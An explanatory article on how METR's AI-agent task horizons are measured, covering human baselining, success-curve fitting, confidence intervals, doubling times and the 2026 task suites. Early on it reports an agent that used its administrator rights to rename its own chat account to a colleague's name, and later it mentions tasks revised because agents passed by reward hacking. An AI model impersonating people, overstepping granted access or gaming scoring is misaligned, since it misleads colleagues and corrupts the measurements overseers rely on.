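# Measuring AI agents' task horizons: how the metrics are built and what they can and cannot show

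## What a task horizon is, and what a budget is

A task horizon, also called a time horizon, expresses what an AI agent can do in units of human working time. (An agent is an AI model that acts in steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser.) An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure. The paper came from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models and has continued the measurements since. Many people now use the horizon to gauge how fast AI is improving, and many misread it. MIT Technology Review blamed the complexity of the measures, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but much of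 the misreading comes simply from readers being unsure what the hours measure.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent working in a simulated software company. It had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent, which had administrator rights in the company chat, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and waited. The run ended 81 turns later with the agent still waiting and nothing copied.

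The agent's running time was 22 minutes, and it took 98 actions. The length of the run could also be counted in tokens, the short words and pieces of words in which developers measure a model's reading and writing. The human time of the task is a separate measure that can't be worked out from the log of the run. To find it, someone would have to time a skilled person doing the task with the same chat and the same computer.

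These lengths can differ greatly. The agent used most of its 98 actions to wait for a reply that could not come, so the run was long because the agent had failed. A better agent would have had a shorter run. Wang and colleagues distinguish the horizon a task requires from the horizon a run realizes, and note that repeated failures can turn a twenty-operation task into eighty operations. Token counts mislead in a similar way. In Vending-Bench, where an agent manages a simulated vending business, a run can exceed 20 million tokens although the individual decisions are simple.

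### The 50% horizon

METR defines a task's length as the time it takes a person with the right skills, which its testers measure or estimate for each task in a fixed collection called a task suite. The 2025 suite had about 170 tasks, nearly all of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. People took three seconds to pick out the shell script from four file names, nine minutes to fix the input files of a molecular dynamics simulation, and 56 minutes to write a script that converts data from one format to another. One of the longer tasks, speeding up a financial backtesting program by writing custom code for graphics chips, took eight hours.

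Agents then attempt the same tasks. Each agent is a model combined with a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools, returns the results and manages the steps. A horizon therefore measures the model and scaffold together, and the same model might have a different horizon with another scaffold. Kwa and colleagues used one basic scaffold for most models but a slightly different one for OpenAI's o1, which seemed to struggle with tools. METR now runs each agent on each task six independent times, and the agent's success rate on a task is the share of those attempts that pass.

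METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, defines the horizon as the task length, measured by how long the task takes a human, at which an agent is predicted to succeed with a given reliability. The prediction comes from a curve that METR fits to the agent's successes and failures. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon, defined the same way, is much shorter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest model in the 2025 study, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes.

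The 50% success rate at a model's horizon describes a mix of tasks, including some at which the model may almost always succeed and others at which it may almost always fail. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded at every attempt on roughly a third, failed at every attempt on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

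A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours. The most common misreading is that an agent can work alone for two hours, which METR explicitly rejects on its page. When agents succeed, they are usually several times faster than people, largely because they take fewer actions. They often write a program in one go and have less to look up. METR does not publish exact running times because they depend heavily on which company's servers run the model and on the setup. An agent can also run for a long time without having a long horizon, as in the example of the agent waiting for Alex Turner.

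It also matters what counts as one task. If an agent solves a thousand one-hour math problems in a row, METR regards that as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people, or a thousand copies of the model, could each solve one problem just as well. The long tasks METR has in mind are more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

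It is unclear how many such tasks exist at great lengths. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, argues that human work gets easier to divide as it gets longer. Splitting a one-hour bug fix between people doesn't help. An eight-hour browser game has parts, but they are hard to build separately. A month-long project may go faster with several people, and projects of several years nearly always consist of smaller ones. If agents could take full advantage of this, one with an 80-hour horizon might make progress on projects of any size. Cotra, who works at METR, doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project that cleanly might itself be a two-month task. But she wonders whether the concept of a task horizon starts to break down at several weeks of work. One of her colleagues has proposed using the calendar time a large team would need instead.

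### What the number does not license

In a METR note from January 2026, a lead author of the 2025 study listed conclusions that people draw from task horizons without good grounds. A horizon of a given length does not mean that people can safely give an agent every shorter task, since some work is worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. Doubling the horizon also does not double the amount of automation, because an agent that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure will take a person longer to fix.

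According to the author, nobody can measure a 99% horizon with the present task suites, although it sounds closer to what an employer needs. Measuring one would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

Even the 50% figure is rough. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and the author claimed to have no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. The human time is how long the task takes someone who is skilled but new to the project, like a freelancer or a recent hire. Somebody who already knows the code may need much less time. These horizons also apply only to software work. For tasks that require operating a computer by looking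 at the screen, the note gives horizons 40 to 100 times shorter.

Very long horizons are hard even to interpret. A three-year horizon could mean that an agent matches a person who gets regular feedback from a manager, or one who does the whole job unaided. METR's suite has no tasks with repeated human feedback, so the author sees no right way to choose between these readings. The author still defends the long-run rate of growth, which is a more solid result than the horizon of any single model.

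### Budgets

A budget is the limit a test designer sets on an agent's attempt at a task, measured in clock time, steps, tokens or money. The attempt ends when the agent reaches that limit. Wang and colleagues include the budget in the specification of a task, along with the goal, the conditions that must hold throughout and the actions the agent may take.

Clock time is the easiest to compare with a person's working day, but it also depends on server speed. A limit on steps avoids that problem, but steps vary in size, since one may be a trivial command and the next may start an hour of computation. Tokens track the model's own work more closely, though they leave out the time its programs take to run, and a token from a large model costs more to produce than one from a small model. Money puts different models on one scale, but it makes the result depend on prices. When prices fall, ten dollars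 buys a longer attempt by the same agent.

Some tests fix the budget and compare scores. Human participants in RE-Bench, a set of seven research engineering problems in machine learning, had eight hours to get the best result they could, so they all used about the same time and their scores differed. HCAST, the larger collection of software tasks in METR's suite, instead fixes a target and measures how long people take to reach it. METR paid them bonuses for succeeding and for being quick.

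A horizon is based mainly on tests like HCAST. METR limits the agent's tokens and time but intends these limits to be generous, and it checks afterwards whether the token budget was sufficient. If it was, the horizon describes how demanding a task the agent can do when resources are not the obstacle. If it was not, the horizon understates the agent's ability. A fixed-budget test instead measures who gets further with the same allowance. An agent that makes quick early gains and then stalls could do best on a one-hour test and still fail most eight-hour tasks.

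The separation is not complete in practice. To include the RE-Bench problems in their suite, Kwa and colleagues assigned each one a human time of eight hours and set the pass mark at the average score of people who had spent seven to nine hours on it.

### Where the idea came from

The word "horizon" entered AI forecasting by way of training costs. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, wanted to know how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI model, and wrote the amount as a product:

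training computation = F × H × KP^α

Here F is the computation the model performs per subjective second (a second of experience at human speed). P is the number of adjustable parameters in the model, and K and α are constants that convert P into the number of data points the model must learn from. H is the "effective horizon length", the number of subjective seconds that go into each data point. Training computation is proportional to H, so raising H from one second to one year increases it about 30-million-fold. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one second to several years plausible. A model that answers customer service calls would need a horizon of a few minutes at most, and probably much less, because much of its learning is about how to produce sensible English from one token to the next. Abilities that evolution shaped over whole generations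 might need a horizon of years.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, credits Cotra's report with introducing the concept of time horizons. The credit is fair for the terminology, but Cotra's H is a property of how a model learns, whereas METR's horizon describes what a finished agent can do.

The closer precursor is a blog post, *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (Ngo, 2023), which proposed replacing the single threshold for artificial general intelligence with the idea of a "t-AGI". A t-AGI is a system that, on most cognitive tasks, beats most human experts who are given time t to do them. A one-second AGI would recognize objects and judge whether a sentence is grammatical. A one-hour AGI would sit exams, write short articles and diagnose patients, and a one-month AGI would found a startup or write an operating system. Ngo thought the systems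 of the day were one-second AGIs, close to becoming one-minute AGIs and a couple of years from becoming one-hour AGIs. The post doesn't consider how much computation the AI uses. Ngo explained in a reply to a reader that the point was to compare what an AI can do in any amount of time with what people can do in a limited time.

METR kept that asymmetry but relaxed nearly every other requirement. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour may be far from a one-hour AGI, because it only has to pass half the time on a suite made up mostly of software tasks, while a t-AGI has to beat most experts across most cognitive work.

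Both versions assume that time is a decent proxy for difficulty, which critics dispute. A reader of Ngo's post pointed out that summarizing a 10,000-page book and doing original research on a new kind of laser sensor might each take a person a month, but expected AI to be able to summarize the book far sooner. *The "Length" of "Horizons"*, a 2025 essay, makes a similar argument by comparing Claude Shannon, who took about five years to discover information theory, with Roald Amundsen, who took about three to sail the Northwest Passage. If time measured difficulty, Amundsen's feat would have been about three-fifths as hard. METR's January note gives an example from software that also fits the assumption poorly. OpenAI found no correlation between a model's success rate on tasks in the SWE-Lancer test and the tasks' monetary value, which ought to be a reasonable proxy for an engineer's hours.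 The note's author could not explain this result.

This seems to me a telling objection to horizons as a universal scale of difficulty.

This objection is weaker against the narrower claim that, within one suite of similar tasks, how long a task takes humans predicts whether agents will fail it. Anyone with the results can check that claim.

### Doubling times

Reports on horizons usually give growth as a doubling time, which is how long the best models' horizon takes to double along the fitted trend. If the doubling time is d months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 212 days, or about seven months, for 2019 to 2025. That is about 1.7 doublings a year, or 3.3-fold growth. Their 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days corresponds to annual growth between 2.8-fold and 4.4-fold. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon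 would grow tenfold in a year.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2-fold | 4-fold |
| 7 months | 3.3-fold | 11-fold |
| 4 months | 8-fold | 64-fold |
| 3.6 months | 10-fold | 102-fold |

Small differences in doubling time lead to large differences in task horizon over a year or two, so it matters which trend a figure describes. Newsroom America gave a doubling time of four months for METR's original plot, which would mean eightfold growth a year, whereas the long-run figure in the 2025 study implies 3.3-fold. Recent models have improved faster than the long-run trend. The January note mentions a roughly sixfold rise in nine months, or a doubling every three and a half months. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's January 2026 update, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024.

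Going from a horizon of one hour to one of 167 hours, a month of full-time work, takes about 7.4 doublings, or 52 months at the slower pace and 27 months at the faster one.

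## Timing people and fitting a success curve: the first METR study

METR estimated the seven-month doubling time by running 13 AI models, released between 2019 and 2025, on 170 tasks. Kwa and colleagues reduced each model's results to a 50% horizon and fitted a line through the horizons. The fitting is simple, but finding out how long the tasks take people required most of the work and most of the judgment calls.

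### The tasks

The tasks came from three collections. HCAST supplied 97, which take people from about one minute to about 30 hours. Each includes instructions, starting files, and a program that scores the result, and an agent can solve all of them by typing commands and editing text. RE-Bench supplied seven research engineering problems. In one, the participant gets a language model with scrambled embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words inside it) and has to restore as much of the model's performance as possible.

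The other 66 tasks take between 1 and 30 seconds. METR wrote them for this study and called them software atomic actions, or SWAA. One task is to pick which of four files, including credentials.txt, is most likely to contain a password. Others involve filling in a missing word of code, doing some arithmetic, or naming the team that should look into an alert.

METR needed these tiny tasks because GPT-3 failed everything that takes a person more than a minute. With HCAST alone, METR could only have tracked progress from 2023 onward. In a reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, Megan Kinniment, one of the paper's authors, described a very early graph that used only HCAST tasks and models released within six months of each other. Extending its trend by one year gave a horizon anywhere between 30 minutes and two years.

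METR staff wrote the SWAA tasks before seeing any model attempt them, and they dropped five of the original 71 because more than one person had failed them. There is a gap between SWAA and HCAST, with few tasks that take between about 15 seconds and four minutes. GPT-3.5 passed 95% of its attempts at SWAA tasks and 1% of its attempts at HCAST tasks, so its horizon falls somewhere in this gap, but there is little data to show exactly where.

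### Timing the baseliners

METR calls the people it timed "baseliners". For HCAST, it hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who had about five years of relevant experience on average. They worked in the same computing environment as the agents, and METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. The study used more than 800 attempts across all three collections, totaling 2,529 hours. Thomas Kwa, the paper's first author, put the cost of timing people at over $150,000.

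The SWAA tasks needed a different procedure because the usual setup adds several or even tens of seconds to every attempt. METR employees did these tasks in a custom web app. The clock started after they had read the general instructions and stopped when they chose an answer. Each task had three or four timed attempts.

METR wanted to time people who might plausibly be given such a task in their job. David Rein, who led the work on HCAST, explained in an interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, that timing random people would be of little use because they don't do this kind of work.

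The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that this compresses differences in difficulty. Multiplying two two-digit numbers by hand takes a couple of minutes. Solving a simple differential equation may take about as long for someone who knows how, but far fewer people do. Rein agreed that the measure leaves out this kind of difficulty and said METR intended that. Many tests already rank questions by how few people can answer them, and models do very well on those tests but still fail at mundane jobs with many steps. METR timed only people with the right expertise because it hoped to measure something closer to the number of actions a task requires.

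This is a reasonable choice, but it makes a horizon a poor guide to how much an agent knows.

### From attempts to a human time

When several people completed a task, Kwa and colleagues took the geometric mean of their times, which is the nth root of the product of n times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. A few people tend to take several times as long as the rest, and the geometric mean reduces their influence on the result. It also predicted the models' success better than the ordinary average did.

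The calculation leaves out failed attempts. METR kept 286 of roughly 460 attempts at HCAST tasks, after removing failures and attempts with other problems, such as the use of forbidden AI tools. It left out failures partly because a failure after three hours shows only that the person would have needed longer, if they could have done the task at all. Using that information properly would take many more attempts per task. METR also thought that many failures had little to do with the task, because some people lacked experience with a particular tool and others got bored or gave up for no clear reason. The bonuses for success and speed added to this problem, because a baseliner who was stuck could earn more by guessing quickly and moving on to an easier task.

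Dropping failed attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are. The *Notes*, written by an HCAST contributor, give an example. Suppose one task takes people anywhere from 1 to 10 hours and another takes anywhere from 1 to 100, with every duration in the range equally likely. If baseliners stop at eight hours, as they mostly did, the successful attempts at both tasks will range from one to eight hours. Both tasks will then get a human time of about four hours, even though very few attempts at the second will succeed.

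The bias is largest for long tasks, where often fewer than half the baseliners succeeded. If it is substantial, the estimates of the models' horizons are too short. The baseliners' unfamiliarity with each project tends to make the estimates too long.

Kwa and colleagues also calculated a horizon for the baseliners themselves, using the same method as for the models. It was about an hour and a half, although METR paid them to spend up to eight hours on a task. They consider this figure artificially low because so many people gave up for reasons of pay. Even so, a model with a 90-minute horizon does not necessarily match a person who has 90 minutes, because the human times leave out failed attempts while the model's failures count in full.

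Overhead also inflates the times for the short tasks. METR staff watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that in tasks of five to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A ten-minute task might therefore contain only five minutes of actual work.

### Tasks that nobody timed

METR had no successful timed attempt for 21 of the HCAST tasks, so it estimated the human time from the length of test runs done under looser conditions and the times of similar tasks. The estimated tasks tend to be hard. Rein's example of a very hard task was to find two inputs that give the same output in a modified version of MD5, an old hashing algorithm. Rein thought METR had only an estimate for it. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), people had been timed on only six of the suite's 14 tasks of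 eight hours or more.

The *Notes* were written by someone who had created one of the estimated tasks and did not trust the estimates at all. METR's main evidence for that task was the number of hours reported by a tester whom the task's creator had recruited, and both earned more if the number was higher. The creator was confident that they had both been honest, but METR's data listed the easy version at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

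To see how much this mattered, the author repeated the analysis without the estimated tasks, and the trend barely changed. This is probably because models nearly always failed these tasks. A model with a one-hour horizon is about equally likely to fail a 10-hour task and an 18-hour task, so errors in the estimated times have little effect on the fit. The author pointed out that this will no longer hold once models start to solve such tasks.

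### Scoring the agents

Each agent attempted each task about eight times. Kwa and colleagues marked every attempt as a pass or a fail, even on tasks with a continuous score, and gave no credit for partial progress. On continuously scored HCAST tasks, an agent passed if it reached the target score that METR had given the baseliners. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed all of its attempts at the SWAA tasks, 58% at HCAST and 4% at RE-Bench.

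Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was about one hour when runs were scored as pass or fail, but nearly two when the study used the continuous scores instead. The researchers thought the higher figure overstated the model's ability, because on most tasks an average score of 0.5 is easier to get than a human-level result half the time.

GPT-2 could not attempt the longer tasks because the scaffold's instructions were too long for the model to process at once. METR assigned it a score of zero on all of them, which was a safe assumption because the much stronger GPT-3 scored zero on the same tasks.

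Human time predicted success well: a straight line relating a task's average success rate to the logarithm of its human time accounted for about 83% of the variation between tasks. This result justifies fitting a curve for each model, but some of the fit comes from the wide range of the suite, whose tasks take people from seconds to many hours. One would expect models to do better at picking out a password file than at writing custom code for graphics chips.

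### The success curve

For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted this formula:

chance of success = logistic(slope × (ln horizon − ln human time))

The logistic function, logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and it equals one half at x = 0. When a task's human time equals the model's horizon, the two logarithms cancel, so x is 0 and the predicted chance of success is 50%. The formula can therefore include the horizon as an unknown to estimate. The slope determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

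The formula is easier to grasp when written in terms of odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

odds of success = (horizon / human time)^slope

With a slope of 1, each doubling of task length halves the odds of success. The odds are even at the horizon, two to one at half the horizon (a 67% chance), and one to two at twice the horizon (a 33% chance). With a slope of 0.5, each doubling would reduce the odds by only about 30%.

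METR fits the curve by finding the horizon and slope that make the model's actual passes and fails most likely. The method borrows from item response theory, which psychologists use to design exams. They usually estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each person together, from the answers. METR instead measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, so it can calculate each model's horizon without data from other models. As a result, the formula has to treat all two-hour tasks as equally hard.

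The fit gives less weight to tasks that come from larger families. HCAST sorts similar tasks into families, such as crossword puzzles of different sizes, and a model that can do one task in a family can probably do the others. Kwa and colleagues gave each task in a family of n tasks a weight of 1/√n. Each task in a family of nine gets a weight of one third, so the whole family counts three times as much as a task that is alone in its family, instead of the nine times it would count with equal weights.

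### Confidence intervals

METR calculated confidence intervals with a bootstrap, which estimates how much a result depends on the particular data used. The computer draws a new set of task families at random from the existing ones, so some families appear more than once and others not at all. It does the same with the tasks inside each family, then with the attempts at each task, and recalculates the horizons. The confidence interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results from 10,000 such rounds.

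The intervals are wide mainly because two tasks that take humans the same time can differ greatly in difficulty for a model. A sample of unusually hard or easy tasks shifts every model's horizon in the same direction, so comparisons between models are more reliable than any one model's horizon. This is also why METR trusted the growth rate more than any single horizon. The bootstrap keeps each task's human time fixed, so the intervals don't account for errors in those times.

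The same procedure made the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 lopsided, with an upper end past 20 hours. The suite has so few long tasks that some of the random draws contained hardly any that Opus failed, and the curves fitted to those draws fell to 50% only at very long task lengths. METR said in its announcement, reproduced in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*, that it did not believe the upper end reflected the model's real ability and that it would be surprised by a horizon above 20 hours.

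### Why the 80% horizon can stand still

The same fitted curve gives the horizon at any other success rate. An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one, so at the 80% horizon:

(50% horizon / 80% horizon)^slope = 4

Solving for the 80% horizon gives:

80% horizon = 50% horizon × (1/4)^(1/slope)

With a slope of 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had almost exactly this ratio, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Anyone who knows both horizons can also calculate the slope by dividing ln 4 by the natural logarithm of the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon.

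On the original suite, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. The ratio is 137/25, or about 5.5, which gives a slope of 1.386/1.701, or about 0.81. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Its ratio is 289/27, or about 10.7, which gives a slope of 1.386/2.371, or about 0.58. The chances of success in the table follow from these slopes.

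| | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 137 minutes | 289 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 25 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Slope | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Predicted success at 1 minute | 98% | 96% |
| Predicted success at 15 minutes | 86% | 85% |
| Predicted success at 1 hour | 66% | 71% |
| Predicted success at 8 hours | 26% | 43% |

Opus's 50% horizon was 2.1 times as long as GPT-5's, but its 80% horizon was only 8% longer. With GPT-5's slope, Opus would have had an 80% horizon of about 53 minutes, but its flatter curve cancelled nearly all of that gain. The two curves cross at tasks that take humans about 20 minutes. GPT-5 has a slightly higher predicted success rate on shorter tasks, and Opus has a higher one on longer tasks, by a growing margin.

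The choice of success rate can reverse a ranking. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model, had an 80% horizon of 32 minutes, longer than Opus's, but its 50% horizon of 173 minutes was shorter than Opus's.

METR attributed Opus's flat curve to its relatively strong results on long tasks. One commenter on the announcement noted that Opus had passed about a quarter of the two- to four-hour tasks and about half of the four- to 16-hour tasks. Another pointed out that the two- to four-hour tasks were mostly about cybersecurity, where Opus did poorly. A logistic curve cannot fall and then rise again, so it flattens out to fit such results. Some of the apparent effect of task length is therefore due to subject matter.

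Failures on very easy tasks also flatten the curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that this tends to lower the 80% horizon and raise the 50% horizon. A model that fails a few ten-second questions can therefore get a longer 50% horizon than if it had answered them correctly.

The two-minute difference between the 80% horizons means little given the uncertainty in GPT-5's estimate. *tdko's Shortform* lists GPT-5's 95% interval as 8 to 65 minutes at the 80% level and 1 to 4.5 hours at the 50% level. The arithmetic shows how the 50% and 80% horizons can diverge, but it can't establish that Opus was no more reliable than GPT-5 on short tasks.

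### What a 50% chance means for a single task

A predicted success rate of 50% could describe an agent with an even chance on every task at its horizon, or one that always solves half of those tasks and never solves the rest. METR found that GPT-5 was in between. It solved about a third of the tasks at its horizon every time, about a third sometimes and about a third never.

The difference matters when an agent can try again. For the coin-tossing agent, a second attempt at every task would raise the share solved at least once from 50% to 75%. For an agent like GPT-5, a second attempt helps only with the tasks it sometimes solves. If it has a 50% chance on each of those, a second attempt raises the overall share from 50% to about 58%. Even with unlimited attempts and someone to pick out the correct result, it would solve only about two thirds of the tasks.

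The division into thirds is somewhat oversimplified, because "always" means only that the agent succeeded in all six of METR's attempts. An agent with a true success rate of 90% on a task would do that about 53% of the time, so GPT-5 would probably fail occasionally on some of the tasks it "always" solved.

An employer who knew in advance which tasks GPT-5 reliably solves could choose two-hour jobs for it with much better than even odds of success. Human completion time alone isn't enough to identify those tasks, but other models' results help somewhat, since models tend to succeed and fail at the same tasks. Kwa and colleagues compared how far each model did better or worse on a task than its curve predicted, and found an average correlation of about 0.4 between models. Some two-hour tasks are evidently harder than others for AI models in general, for reasons other than how long they take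 people.

### The trend as of March 2025

The last step was to plot the logarithm of each model's horizon against the date its developer announced it, and to fit a straight line. On such a plot, a straight line means exponential growth. GPT-4o had a horizon of about 9 minutes, the second version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet 29 minutes, o1 39 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 59 minutes. The slope gave the doubling time of 212 days, which a later revision of the paper changed to 207. The line accounted for at least 96% of the variation. An increase of the same number of minutes each year fitted the data poorly.

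The estimated doubling time depended on the period chosen. Without the SWAA tasks, and using only models from 2023 onwards, it was 191 days. With models from 2024 alone, it was about three months. In March 2025 METR could not tell whether growth had really sped up or whether a few strong models, including o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, happened to lie above the trend line. Rein told AXRP in September 2025 that a four-month doubling time had predicted the newer models much better than the seven-month one, but he called fitting separate lines to 10 or 15 points "pretty sketchy".

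The 80% horizon doubled every 213 days, almost the same rate as the 50% horizon, and was about a fifth as long throughout. By the formula above, a constant ratio between the two horizons means a constant slope, here about 0.86. Between 2019 and early 2025, the success curve therefore moved towards longer tasks without changing its shape much, so a doubling of the 50% horizon meant roughly a doubling of the 80% horizon too, though this no longer held by the end of 2025, with Opus 4.5.

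## Longer tasks for stronger models: the 2026 task suites

By the end of 2025, METR was running short of tasks that the best agents failed. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most tasks in the original suite, now called TH1, took people eight hours or less, and Claude Opus 4.5 already had a horizon of nearly five hours. METR released two larger suites in 2026, Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1) in January and TH2 in November.

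### Saturation

A suite is saturated when it has too few tasks that the best agents fail. To locate an agent's horizon, METR needs easier tasks that the agent mostly solves and harder ones that it mostly fails. The newsletter Understanding AI describes this as bracketing a model's capabilities. Without the harder tasks, the results give a rough lower limit for the horizon but little information about the upper limit. If an agent passed every task, a longer horizon would always fit its results better than a shorter one, so the data alone would not give a finite estimate.

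The estimates become imprecise long before an agent passes everything. TH1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Suppose, for simplicity, that each of them takes exactly eight hours and that every agent's success curve has a slope of 0.6, close to the slope for Opus 4.5. The formula for the success curve then gives these results:

| 50% horizon | Predicted success on eight-hour tasks | Expected passes out of 31 |
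|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 50% | 15 or 16 |
| 16 hours | 60% | 19 |
| 32 hours | 70% | 22 |
| 64 hours | 78% | 24 |
| 128 hours | 84% | 26 |

Between 32 and 128 hours, about two more passes double the estimated horizon. The number of passes can easily vary by more than two, depending on which tasks happen to be in the suite. An agent with a true horizon of 32 hours could plausibly pass anywhere from 17 to 27 of the 31 tasks, which would give estimates from about 11 to about 190 hours. METR's real estimates also use hundreds of attempts at shorter tasks, which help determine the slope but can't directly show where a strong agent starts to fail.

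### TH1.1: more long tasks, fewer of them timed

METR expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228. It added 73 tasks from HCAST that had not been in the first study but had since passed METR's quality checks. It also removed 15 tasks and revised 53, mostly because the instructions were confusing, the scoring contained errors, or agents could easily pass by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task (reward hacking). Twenty-six of the revised tasks received a new human completion time.

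The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. This tightened the estimate for Opus 4.5, lowering the upper end of its interval from about 21 hours to about 12 even though the estimated horizon rose slightly. But METR had times measured from human baseliners for only five of the 31 long tasks (16%), compared with six of the 14 in TH1 (43%).

METR changed its evaluation software at the same time, which made it harder to tell why the estimates moved. It switched from Vivaria, which it had built in 2023, to Inspect, an open-source program from the UK AI Security Institute that many other testers also use. To separate the two changes, METR ran five models on the old tasks with both programs. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher with Vivaria, so they were probably somewhat sensitive to the scaffold and its instructions. GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes with Vivaria and 6 minutes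 with Inspect. METR also ran three models on the new suite with both programs, and the differences were very small. It concluded that the software accounted for a relatively small share of the changes in the estimates, and that most came from the new tasks and random variation between runs.

That random variation can be large. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon on the old tasks was 122 minutes with Vivaria and 164 minutes with Inspect, about a third longer, although METR found no statistically significant difference between its task scores with the two tools.

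METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models that had TH1 horizons. It skipped some models because their developers had withdrawn them, some because they would have needed major changes to the scaffold, and some because they had been far behind the best models at release. The older models' horizons fell and the newer models' rose:

| Model | TH1 horizon | TH1.1 horizon | TH1.1 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
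| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | 1.6–7.5 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes |

Comparisons between models are more reliable than individual horizon estimates, but they still depend on the task suite. Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.1 times as long as GPT-5's on TH1 but only 1.5 times as long on TH1.1.

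Lower estimates for old models and higher ones for new models make progress look faster. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 came out about two years before Opus 4.5. On TH1, Opus's horizon was 34 times as long, which is about five doublings. On TH1.1 it was 89 times as long, or about six and a half doublings in the same two years. METR's fitted trends changed in the same direction:

| Models included in the trend | Doubling time, TH1 | Doubling time, TH1.1 |
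|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row hardly changed, partly because METR reused the TH1 estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The estimate for GPT-4 is lower, which makes growth look slower before 2023 and faster afterwards. Over the whole period, the two effects roughly cancel out. For models from 2023 onwards, the new figure implies nearly sevenfold growth a year, compared with 4.6-fold on TH1.

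METR noted that the new doubling time for models from 2023 onwards is within the old confidence interval, but it is only just inside. METR also acknowledged that the interval describes how much the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and 155 of the 228 tasks in TH1.1 were already in TH1. Replacing about a third of the suite, along with smaller changes to the software and the choice of models, moved the doubling time almost as far as METR would have expected from replacing all of it. METR explained that the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid criteria for choosing them. A measured doubling time therefore depends partly on which tasks are in the suite, even when every task is a good one.

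### Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview

The additional long tasks were soon too few to measure new models precisely. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR added it to its results on 20 February 2026. Cotra gives Opus 4.6's horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In the simplified example above, those limits would correspond to passing about 14 and 24 of the 31 long tasks.

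Understanding AI reported that David Rein of METR wrote on Twitter, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Cotra did not take the 12-hour figure literally either. She was more impressed by the results on individual tasks. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours. Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four that it solved reliably.

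In January, Cotra predicted that the best model at the end of 2026 would have a horizon of about 24 hours. The long-run trend suggested a little less than 20, but she went higher because growth might have sped up. By early March she thought her forecast was much too low, partly because of evidence from outside METR's suite. Agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take one person weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but better than a naive reading of the agents' horizons would have suggested. The projects were very well specified, though, so they don't show that agents could do a typical month of an engineer's work.

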